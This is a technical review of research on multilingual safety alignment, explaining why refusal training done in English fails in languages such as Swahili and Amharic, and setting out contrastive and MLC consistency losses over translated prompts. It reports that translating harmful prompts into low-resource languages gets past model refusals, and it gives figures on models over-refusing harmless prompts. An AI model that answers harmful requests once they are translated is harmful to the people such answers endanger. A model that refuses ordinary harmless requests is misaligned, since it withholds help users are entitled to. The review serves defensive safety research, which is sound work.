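# Representation alignment and consistency losses on parallel multilingual prompts

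## Why refusal learned in English may not reach other languages

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it as a chatbot. Most of the examples in that training are in English, and a model that refuses a request in English will often answer it in Swahili or Pashto. One remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalises the model for treating translations of a prompt differently. Representation alignment losses penalise differences in the model's internal vectors, and output consistency losses penalise differences in its answers.

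In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages (those with little text in the training data) and got past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time. In high-resource languages, the rate stayed below 15%. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) recount that result in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies. They attribute the weakness to uneven coverage of languages in pretraining, a shortage of preference data in the languages themselves, and poor transfer of what the model has learned internally about safety. They also cite a lack of culturally aware evaluation, though that explains why developers miss the failures more than why the failures occur.

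### From a prompt to a vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The updated vector is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is used throughout this literature, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the prompt's final token to assign a probability to every possible first token of its answer.

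Parallel prompts are the same request written in several languages, usually by machine translation. They rarely have the same number of tokens, so comparing them requires one vector per prompt. The more common choice is the hidden state of the last token. Because that token comes after all the others, only its state can draw on the whole prompt. The model also uses this state to produce the first word of its reply. The alternative, mean pooling, averages the hidden states of all the tokens. This reduces the influence of any single position but includes early tokens, whose states contain nothing about the text that follows them.

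### What fine-tuning and DPO teach

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts *x* with good responses *y* and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

For safety training, *x* might be a request for help with a poisoning and *y* a polite refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to each prompt, a preferred one *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, and widens the gap between their probabilities. In simplified form:

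$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{P_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The full method also compares each probability with that of a frozen copy of the starting model and multiplies the logarithm by a constant.

Both losses are computed on specific strings of text. If every response is an English refusal of an English prompt, training directly raises the probability of English refusals after English prompts. Refusal in another language, such as Swahili, can improve only as a side effect, through parameters that the model uses for both languages.

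*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safety training in English improves safety in other languages. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 2,835 English preference pairs and tested it on 180 prompts in ten languages. The share of answers judged safe rose from 93.3% to 99.4% in English. It rose by about 17 points in Bengali, from 53.3%, and in Urdu, from 33.9%. In Swahili it went from 6.1% to 7.2%, a difference of two prompts. Which languages lag depends on the model. Before this training, Google's Gemma-2-9B was already at 94.4% in Swahili but at 18.9% in Kurdish. After English DPO, Kurdish was slightly lower, at 16.6%.

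*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that English-only alignment does not make models safe in other languages, even when the categories of harm are identical, and that safety carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), the SFT and DPO baselines on the newer Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to about 95% of Swahili attack prompts, compared with fewer than 10% of Italian ones.

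The obvious fix is to supply safe responses in every language, but this takes a great deal of generation and checking. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, did something similar with an automated pipeline that produced more than a million validated prompts in 44 languages. Fine-tuning the open model Olmo-3-7B on harmful and harmless examples from this corpus cut successful attacks across languages from 21.5% to 4.3%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 2.7% to 28.4%, and a further round of DPO reduced these only to 19.8%.

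### How large the gap is

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts machine-translated from English. It classed languages as high-resource if they make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, and low-resource if they make up less than 0.1%. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The table shows refusal rates for English and the six low-resource languages, with harmful prompts before the slash and harmless prompts after it.

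| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

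The refusal rate on harmless prompts, the second number in each cell, matters as much as the rate on harmful ones. Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts, a higher rate than in Swahili, but it also refuses 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts. In Amharic, it refuses harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. The model does not usefully distinguish harmful from harmless requests in either language.

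Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals. Human annotators rechecked 600 of the low-resource answers and agreed with 92.5% of its labels, but they counted 127 refusals where it had counted 146. The true refusal rates in low-resource languages are therefore probably a little lower than the table shows.

Newer models vary more. Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often models complied unsafely with harmful prompts, comparing 200 English requests with translated variants in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied unsafely with none of the English originals and 13.7% of the variants. Qwen3.5-27B stayed near zero on both. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, at 13.0%, than in translation, at 5.3%. The variants also use different harmful terms, so language may not account for all of the difference. Still, a large gap is clearly not inevitable, and anyone who wants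 to close one should first check that their model has it.

Evidence on closed models is thinner. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but between 35% and 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. However, the test had only 14 prompts per language, and the African-language prompts placed the request inside a cultural story while the English ones did not. The scoring also searched for English refusal phrases, so it could miss a refusal written in Yoruba. Safety also varies among high-resource languages. In Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues' *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 98.8% of French prompts about tax crime and 67.7% of Italian ones.

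A model that answers a harmful Swahili request may not represent the request as harmful, or it may do so and answer anyway. Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. They averaged the last-token hidden states of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages at a middle layer, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction". They then scored prompts in the other languages by how far their hidden states lay along this direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in some languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states during generation restored many of the missing refusals.

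This is encouraging for efforts to repair refusal by moving hidden states, since these models already contain much of the needed information, but in the wrong place. However, moving hidden states doesn't guarantee refusal. In the full method, a classifier decided which prompts should get the added direction. It correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts in Qwen, but the model still failed to refuse most of the flagged prompts.

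### A loss that needs only translated prompts

The losses in this literature leave the safety supervision where it is plentiful. One language, usually English, serves as the anchor: SFT or DPO runs on its prompts and responses as before. The other languages contribute translated prompts and no responses. Bu and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

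where the first term is the ordinary safety loss, the second penalises differences between parallel prompts, and λ sets the weight of the second. The division of labour matters. A model that helps with a crime in every language is perfectly consistent, so the second term alone gives no reason to refuse. The anchor supervision has to provide that.

Take the request "How can I steal a car?" and its Swahili translation, "Ninawezaje kuiba gari?" Suppose the model refuses the first and answers the second. A representation alignment loss feeds both prompts through the model and takes one vector for each at some chosen layer. A simple version of the penalty is

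$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{en}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{sw}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the vectors towards each other. The loss is not computed from the model's answers, so the method assumes that the later layers handle similar vectors similarly and that a Swahili vector close to the English one will also lead to a refusal. Bu and colleagues make this assumption explicit by modelling the consistency of the responses as proportional to the similarity of the representations.

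An output consistency loss compares the model's answers to the same prompt in different languages, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. It penalises mismatches, such as refusing to explain how to steal a car in English but giving instructions in Swahili. This targets the behaviour developers care about and makes no assumption about hidden states. However, a good reply to the Swahili prompt is a refusal in Swahili, and a loss that matched the two answers token by token would push the model to answer Swahili speakers in English.

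Both approaches descend from older work on encoders, which turn text into vectors rather than generate text. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) surveys this work. LASER (2019) took sentence vectors from a translation system. Multilingual Sentence-BERT (2020) trained a model to give a translation the same vector as its English original, and LaBSE (2022) learned to find a sentence's translation among other sentences. InfoXLM (2021) built a similar sentence-matching objective into a general-purpose encoder, while xTune (2021) penalised changes in an encoder's predictions when a translation replaced the input. The usual aim was to train a classifier on labelled English text and use it in languages without labelled text. Refusal is a harder case because a chatbot must also reply in the right language. Hämmerl and colleagues warn that complete alignment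 may be impossible without discarding language-specific information, which a generative model needs.

### Safety rate, attack success rate and agreement

In the experiments, the safety rate is the share of test prompts that get a response judged safe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged unsafe, so lower is better. The judge is nearly always another language model.

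The safety rate and the attack success rate (ASR) add up to 100% if they are measured on the same harmful prompts and the judge has only two possible verdicts. In practice they often come from different tests. Bu and colleagues compute the safety rate on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preference data, where GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 10 and safe answers should score above 5. They compute ASR on MultiJail, a set of 315 unsafe prompts with human-checked translations, where the judge can also label an answer "invalid" if it is unnatural or irrelevant. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a safety rate of 6.1% in Swahili on the first test and an ASR of only 30.8% on the second. Neither score can be converted into the other, and answers that are neither unsafe nor proper refusals can lower a model's ASR and make it look safer than it is.

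Averages over languages also hide whether the same prompt gets the same treatment everywhere. Pairwise agreement (PAG) measures that. For a prompt *q* in *m* languages, let *vᵢ* be the safety verdict on the response in language *i*. Then

$$\text{PAG}(q) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{I}[v_i = v_j]$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. The fraction in front is one divided by the number of language pairs, so PAG is the share of pairs that agree.

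Suppose a model responds safely to a prompt in English, Chinese and Bengali but unsafely in Swahili. Of the six language pairs, the three without Swahili agree and the three with it do not, so PAG is 3/6, or 0.5. If two responses are safe and two are unsafe, only two pairs agree and PAG falls to 0.33. If all four are unsafe, all six pairs agree and PAG is 1, so PAG means little unless a safety rate is reported with it.

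PAG also has a minimum above zero. With ten languages, the minimum is 0.44, because a split of five safe and five unsafe leaves 20 of the 45 pairs in agreement. Bu and colleagues report an average PAG of 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before their training, 0.54 after English-only DPO, and 0.97 when they add their Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss on translated prompts.

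## Contrastive alignment: pulling translations together and other sentences apart

A model can reduce the simple penalty 1 − cos to zero by giving every prompt the same vector. A contrastive loss rules this out by also penalising similarity between sentences that are not translations of each other. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) adds such a loss to the fine-tuning of chat models. Several later papers use this method as a baseline and call it MidAlign.

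### From a batch of sentences to a loss

Training alternates between two kinds of step. In a task step, the model learns from prompts and answers in the ordinary way. In an alignment step, it only reads a batch of sentence pairs, each consisting of an English sentence and its translation, and produces no answer. Liu and Niehues use mean pooling at one layer in the middle of the network to get one vector **h** per sentence. They then take the cosine between a sentence *s* and each candidate *v* in the batch, including the true translation *t*, and compute

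$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{h}_s, \mathbf{h}_t)/\tau)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{B}} \exp(\cos(\mathbf{h}_s, \mathbf{h}_v)/\tau)}$$

The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the correct translation from a set of candidates, where candidates with closer vectors are more likely to be picked. The wrong candidates are called negatives, and they are easy to collect because two sentences drawn at random from a corpus almost never mean the same thing. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probability favours the closest candidate.

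Suppose the English sentence is "How can I steal a car?" and the candidates are its Swahili translation and two other Swahili sentences, one about baking bread and one about a train. The cosines are 0.8 for the translation and 0.3 and 0.1 for the others. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 2.23, 1.35 and 1.11, so the translation gets a share of 0.476 and the loss is about 0.74. At temperature 0.1, the exponentials are 2,981, 20 and 2.7, so the translation's share is above 0.99 and the loss is about 0.008.

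| Cosine with the translation | Cosines with the other two | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.75, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In the second row, a sentence about selling a car replaces the one about bread, and its vector is almost as close to the English one as the true translation's is. This barely changes the loss at temperature 1 but raises it about sixtyfold at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on wrong sentences whose vectors are close to the English one, and gives little weight to those the model already separates well.

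Liu and Niehues tuned the temperature on held-out translation data and chose 0.1 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), which uses MidAlign as a baseline, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and chose 0.1 for all three of its models, including the newer Qwen3-4B. The temperature will probably need to be tuned again for each new model.

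### What the negatives do

The last row of the table shows a complete collapse, in which every sentence has the same vector. All candidates then get equal shares, so the loss is the logarithm of their number. With 32 candidates that is 3.47, no better than guessing, whereas the plain cosine penalty would be zero.

Total collapse is unlikely in practice, since it would ruin the model's answers and the task steps would work against it. Partial collapse, with all the vectors crowded into a narrow cone, is more plausible. Language models tend this way even without alignment training. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.98 between Spanish sentences and their English translations in XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, before any alignment. A high cosine is poor evidence of shared meaning if unrelated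 sentences score nearly as high. The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged.

The choice of negatives also determines what kind of alignment the training enforces. Hämmerl and colleagues call alignment "weak" if a sentence is closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the other language. "Strong" alignment requires the sentence to be closer to its translation than to other sentences in its own language too. For example, the English car-theft prompt would have to be closer to its Swahili translation than to an English question about selling a car. Training for strong alignment requires negatives from both languages.

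In safety training, the negatives could help prevent over-refusal. They push "How can I steal a car?" away from "How can I sell a car?", and a model must distinguish the two to refuse the first and answer the second. But they also push apart requests about car theft and poisoning, even though the model should refuse both. The loss limits only overall similarity, so these requests can still share a component, such as the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues extracted, but the loss does nothing to preserve it.

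As written, the loss changes both vectors, so the English vector may drift towards the Swahili one, which would be undesirable if English is the anchor language. Liu and Niehues tried a stop-gradient, which treats the English vector as a fixed target and trains only the other language to match it, but they left it out because it gave no consistent gain. They were measuring performance on ordinary tasks, though, and the case for protecting English is stronger when the other languages should copy its refusals.

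### The experiments

Liu and Niehues tested the method on the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For Llama, these matrices had about 21 million parameters, roughly 0.25% of the model. The loss contrasted each alignment sentence with the others in a minibatch of 32. Larger batches, which usually help contrastive learning, brought no consistent improvement.

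Their main task was slot filling, in which a voice assistant extracts details from a command. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model should return "five am" as the time and "this week" as the date. There are 60 possible categories, and the output must follow a strict format. The researchers trained the model on this task in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish and tested it in those languages and 15 others. For alignment, they paired English with Japanese, Javanese, Swahili, Tagalog and Welsh, the languages to which an earlier model had transferred worst. The parallel text came from Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences for language learners, which supplied only 264 pairs for Javanese, 371 for Swahili and 823 for Welsh.

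The table compares ordinary task training with the alternating method. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when the model misses details or invents them. Retrieval accuracy is how often comparing vectors picks out a sentence's translation from 997 candidates, averaged over layers and language pairs.

| | Llama, task only | Llama, with alignment | Qwen, task only | Qwen, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
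| F1, 5 task-training languages | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| F1, 15 transfer languages | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| F1, 5 aligned languages among them | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Retrieval accuracy, % | 39.4 | 73.2 | 20.9 | 20.5 |

The gains in the aligned languages come almost entirely from the three that started lowest. On Llama, Javanese rose by 7.2 points, Welsh by 5.4 and Swahili by 4.9, while Japanese and Tagalog, which started above 60, each rose by less than one. The pattern is the same on Qwen, where Welsh rose from 27.0 to 36.5. These gains are respectable for a few hundred sentence pairs, but most of the gap with English remains. Swahili reached 47.7 on Llama, compared with 82.0 for English.

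Aligning Llama's English with Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish gave an average of 60.4 over the 15 transfer languages, practically the same as without alignment. Aligning it with Greek, Hindi, Thai and Turkish gave 61.4. The best candidates for alignment therefore seem to be the languages the model handles worst, which are also the ones where refusals tend to fail.

Results on other tasks were less even. Llama was tested on translating from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, none of which appeared in its training for the experiment. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 79.6 to 80.7, while Qwen's stayed at 76.9. On a task of extracting names from longer passages into a structured format, Llama gained only half a point across the transfer languages. Liu and Niehues suggest that aligning single sentences is poorly suited to longer text. They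 also report some losses in the languages with task training.

The tests did not measure safety behaviour, since they included no harmful requests and no count of refusals. Slot filling does resemble refusal in one way, because a model learns the skill through fine-tuning in some languages and may or may not apply it in others. But the task training covered five languages, because training in English alone gave much weaker transfer. A safety method that uses English as its only anchor faces a harder transfer problem.

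### Better retrieval does not guarantee better transfer

On Qwen, slot filling improved in the aligned languages but retrieval did not. Liu and Niehues suggest that retrieval was harder to improve because the original model scored 0% in many low-resource languages. In the translation experiment, which covered mostly better-resourced languages, the loss did raise Qwen's retrieval, from 38.8% to 75.6%. Some of the test sentences had also appeared in that experiment's training data, so the second figure may be too high.

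Llama showed the opposite mismatch. Retrieval nearly doubled, but the ten transfer languages without alignment data gained only about 0.4 points on average on the slot-filling task. Five of them improved and five got worse, and most of the average gain came from Greek and Icelandic, which improved by 3 points each. Liu and Niehues describe this as a general improvement in transfer, but these results are weak evidence for that.

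Before training, languages with better retrieval also showed better transfer. This correlation helped motivate the method, but it doesn't establish that raising retrieval will raise transfer. Veitsman and colleagues tested this directly by aligning XLM-R on four language pairs and then training it to classify sentences by topic in English. When they trained only a final classification layer, contrastive sentence alignment raised average accuracy across nine languages by 10 to 15 points, from a baseline of 72%. When they trained the whole model, accuracy was 88% without alignment, and adding alignment changed it by at most a point. Alignment had made useful information easier to extract, but ordinary training could extract it anyway. They also found that the gradients of the alignment and classification losses were often nearly at right angles, which means that a step that reduces one loss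 has little effect on the other.

XLM-R is far smaller than a chat model and generates no text, so the numbers may not hold for chat models. Still, closer vectors or better retrieval alone do not show that a model will refuse in more languages.

### Other languages, other kinds of text

Liu and Niehues trained Llama on the contrastive loss alone, with no task, and measured retrieval across 20 languages to see how far alignment spreads. Before this training, the model scored 39.1%. Aligning English with five languages raised the score to 80.2%. Aligning it only with German gave 71.9%, and Spanish or Chinese alone gave about the same. One language pair therefore produced roughly four-fifths of the gain from five, which suggests that the model mostly learns a general tendency to separate meaning from language.

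The kind of text mattered somewhat more. With German as the only partner language, training on sentences from the same source as the retrieval test gave a score of 77.7%, compared with 71.9% for the short Tatoeba sentences and 68.5% for transcripts of public talks. This is a reason to hope that harmless parallel text, which is much easier to obtain than translated harmful prompts, would provide some of the same benefit in safety training. But these are retrieval scores, which have the weakness already described.

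Languages in non-Latin scripts benefited less. Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Urdu gained an average of 0.5 points in slot filling, compared with 1.5 across all the transfer languages. Liu and Niehues attribute this to tokenization: models often split these scripts into fragments that don't correspond to words or parts of words, so averaging over tokens may summarize the sentence poorly. But much of the difference may come from alignment data, which only one of these five languages (Japanese) had, compared with four of the ten Latin-script languages. Whether script limits the gains matters for refusal because several of the weakest languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests, including Amharic, Burmese and Khmer, use non-Latin scripts.

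### Adding alignment to a finished model

Alternating between the two losses doubles the training required and needs the original task data, so Liu and Niehues tried training one set of LoRA matrices on the task and another separately on the contrastive loss, then merging them in a weighted average with 0.9 on the task matrices. With the merged matrices, Llama's transfer score on slot filling was 61.3, compared with 61.7 for joint training and 60.2 for training on the task alone. In translation from English into unseen languages, the merged model scored 80.2 on COMET, which was about half the improvement that joint training gave.

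A developer who has already done safety training, or who downloaded a model without its safety data, could in principle add cross-lingual alignment in the same way. But averaging weights can weaken either component, so refusals might not persist after merging or spread to other languages.

### Later variants

Contrastive losses are still standard for models built to produce sentence vectors, such as *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026). Their use in text-generating models is newer, and *Improving In-context Learning of Multilingual Generative Language Models with Cross-lingual Alignment* (2023) was an early attempt. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) re-ran the 2023 paper's contrastive step on a small English model and found an average gain of 1.2 points over plain fine-tuning in the new language. Most of the scores were close to random guessing, so the result is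 weak evidence about larger models.

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) is a more useful replication. It applied Liu and Niehues's loss to Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, training all of the model's weights. Accuracy on a translated general-knowledge exam rose by an average of 2.3 points across six languages, but accuracy on culture-specific questions fell. Fine-tuning on the same translated instructions without the loss raised exam accuracy by 0.9 points, so the alignment step and its parallel text added about 1.4.

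The largest reported gains come from Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*. They taught Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B facts about Singaporean culture in English and tested them in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They applied a contrastive loss in both directions between English and the other language, first on sentences and then on paragraphs. They also trained the models to reason in English before answering in the user's language. With this reasoning step alone, linguists judged 38% of Gemma's Tamil answers complete and free of factual errors. Adding contrastive training on sentences raised this to 55%, and adding paragraphs raised it to 60%. The contrastive phase also included ordinary next-word prediction, and the main comparison has no version with next-word prediction but without the contrastive loss, so the loss may not account for the whole gain. Even so, this is the closest of these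 experiments to the refusal problem, because the models learned the new material in English and had to use it in other languages.

Making a model's representations of different languages more similar can make it harder for the model to answer in the right language. To counter this, *AlignX* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second loss at the final layer, where a small classifier has to tell from the hidden states whether two sentences are in the same language. In tests on the original LLaMA-7B with five European languages, 12.6% of translations were in the wrong language with only the contrastive loss, and 4.2% with both losses. Compared with the same training without them, the two losses improved average translation quality on Llama 2, but not on Llama 3 with ten languages.

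Other researchers have questioned whether an averaged hidden state is the right thing to align. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) aligns soft-token embeddings instead. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, argue that features pointing in different directions can cancel out when averaged over a sentence. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Their loss trains the model to use the same experts, in the same proportions, for a translation as for the English original, and it updates the model only through the translation. With 200,000 sentence pairs per language, this method beat ordinary training in 13 of 14 model-language combinations and tied in the other, with an average gain of 0.9 points.

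Bandarkar and colleagues use no negatives in their router loss. They argue that mixture-of-experts training already spreads tokens evenly across the experts, which makes a collapse unlikely. They also tried a plain cosine loss on averaged hidden states, in one small model and two languages. Average benchmark scores rose from 26.1 to 26.3 in Sinhala and fell from 37.4 to 36.9 in Hungarian, while the router loss improved both. Because the cosine loss had no negatives either, this result is stronger evidence against that loss than against contrastive alignment.

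## Pulling all translations of a prompt onto one direction: the MLC loss

The losses described so far mostly compare sentences two at a time. A prompt in ten languages gives 45 pairs, and a method that matches the other languages to English uses only nine of them. Bu and colleagues wanted a single update to move all the translations together. Their Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss measures how far the vectors of all the translations are from lying on one line. It uses no negative examples, and no language serves as a fixed target.

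### From a set of vectors to a loss

For each translation, the method takes the hidden state **h** of the last prompt token, by default at the model's final layer. It applies a linear projection, **r** = *W***h** + **b**, and divides the result by its length to get a unit vector **z**. Training adjusts *W* and **b** along with the model, but they serve only to compute the loss, and the model answers prompts without them. With *m* languages, the unit vectors form the columns of a matrix:

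$$\mathbf{Z} = [\mathbf{z}_1, \mathbf{z}_2, \ldots, \mathbf{z}_m]$$

Vectors are collinear if they lie on the same line through the origin. If the columns of **Z** are collinear, each is a multiple of one vector, so **Z** has rank 1. Rank is a poor training target because it takes only whole-number values and the slightest disturbance can change it. Bu and colleagues therefore minimise the distance from **Z** to the nearest rank-1 matrix.

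The singular value decomposition gives this distance. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$\mathbf{Z} = \sum_{j} \sigma_j \mathbf{u}_j \mathbf{v}_j^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \cdots \geq 0$$

The vectors **u***ⱼ* are perpendicular directions in the representation space. The entries of **v***ⱼ* give each language's share in direction *j*, and the singular value σ*ⱼ* gives the strength of that direction. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the nearest rank-1 matrix is the first piece, σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ, so the squared distance to it is the sum of the squares of the other singular values.

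The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of **Z**. Each of the *m* columns has length 1, so this total is always *m*, and

$$\lVert \mathbf{Z} - \sigma_1 \mathbf{u}_1 \mathbf{v}_1^{\top} \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sigma_j^2 = m - \sigma_1^2$$

Bringing the translations onto one line therefore means raising the largest singular value. This value is 1 when all the vectors are at right angles to each other and √*m* when they are collinear, which is about 3.16 for ten languages.

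The loss applies a softmax to the singular values, with a temperature τ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

averaged over the prompts in a batch. This looks like the contrastive loss, but the competitors are different. In the contrastive loss, a translation competes with other sentences. Here the main direction of one prompt's translations competes with the other directions of the same translations.

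For unit vectors, the largest singular value, σ₁, cannot exceed √*m*, and because the squared singular values add up to *m*, raising σ₁ must shrink the others. Therefore, neither of the reasons Bu and colleagues give for using a softmax instead of simply maximising σ₁ applies to unit vectors. They say that the simple objective is unbounded and that it does nothing to suppress the other directions. The softmax does change the strength of the gradient at each stage of training.

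The MLC loss is the consistency term in the combined objective, with weight λ. In the main experiments, the safety term is DPO on English preference pairs.

### The case of two languages

Suppose the English and Swahili versions of "How can I steal a car?" have unit vectors with cosine *c*. The matrix of their cosines, **Z**ᵀ**Z**, has ones on the diagonal and *c* elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1 + *c* and 1 − *c*, and the singular values of **Z** are the square roots, √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). For positive *c*, the loss becomes

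$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{1+c} - \sqrt{1-c}}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

The table gives its value at temperature 0.2, which Bu and colleagues recommend, next to the simple cosine penalty.

| Cosine *c* | Singular values | Squared distance to rank 1 | MLC loss, τ = 0.2 | Simple penalty, 1 − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.10, 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
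| 0.5 | 1.22, 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.38, 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| −0.9 | 1.38, 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.9 |

Most of the drop in the loss happens as the cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. After that, making the vectors identical reduces the loss only a little further, whereas the simple penalty keeps falling at the same rate until the cosine reaches 1. Bu and colleagues therefore describe MLC as a softer constraint. It may let the two vectors differ somewhat, for instance in what they contain about the language of the prompt.

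In the last row, a cosine of −0.9 gets the same low loss as 0.9, because two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions lie on nearly the same line. If the two vectors started at an obtuse angle, the loss would push them further apart. A low loss therefore guarantees similar vectors only if their cosine is positive. This probably matters little in practice, since the hidden states of language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, where cosines are positive.

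### A majority can outvote a single language

With more than two languages, the loss also depends on how the disagreement is distributed, and it can be almost zero even when one language is very poorly aligned with the rest. If ten translations form two groups of five, with identical vectors inside each group and a right angle between the groups, the two nonzero singular values are both √5 and the loss at temperature 0.2 is 0.69. If nine translations have identical vectors and only the Swahili one is at a right angle to them, the singular values are 3 and 1, followed by zeros, and the loss is about 0.00005.

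The loss is therefore weak when only one language is an outlier, but effective when many are. This suits a model like Qwen2.5-7B, which handles five of the ten languages poorly. It would be much less suitable for adding one new language to a well-aligned model. A higher temperature helps in that case. At τ = 1, the loss is 0.43 with Swahili at a right angle and 0.32 with perfect alignment, so training can still lower it. This agrees with Bu and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures impose a stronger constraint and produce safer models.

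The loss treats English like any other language. Training pulls every vector towards the leading direction **u**₁, and how strongly it pulls depends on how much the vector already contributes to that direction. Because **u**₁ comes from the whole set of translations, English can move towards the other languages, and they can move towards English. Only the DPO term treats English differently, although Bu and colleagues describe their method as aligning languages towards a strong anchor such as English. If the model stays safe in English, it is because DPO keeps training English safety while the vectors move.

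### No term keeps different prompts apart

The softmax over singular values comes from work on video. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used it to align the images, audio, subtitles and caption of the same clip. An earlier method minimised the volume of the shape spanned by the vectors, which is the product of the singular values. The volume falls to zero as soon as one singular value does, even if the remaining vectors still point in different directions. In training from scratch, Liu and colleagues found that the volume method mainly reduced one singular value, while theirs reduced all but the largest.

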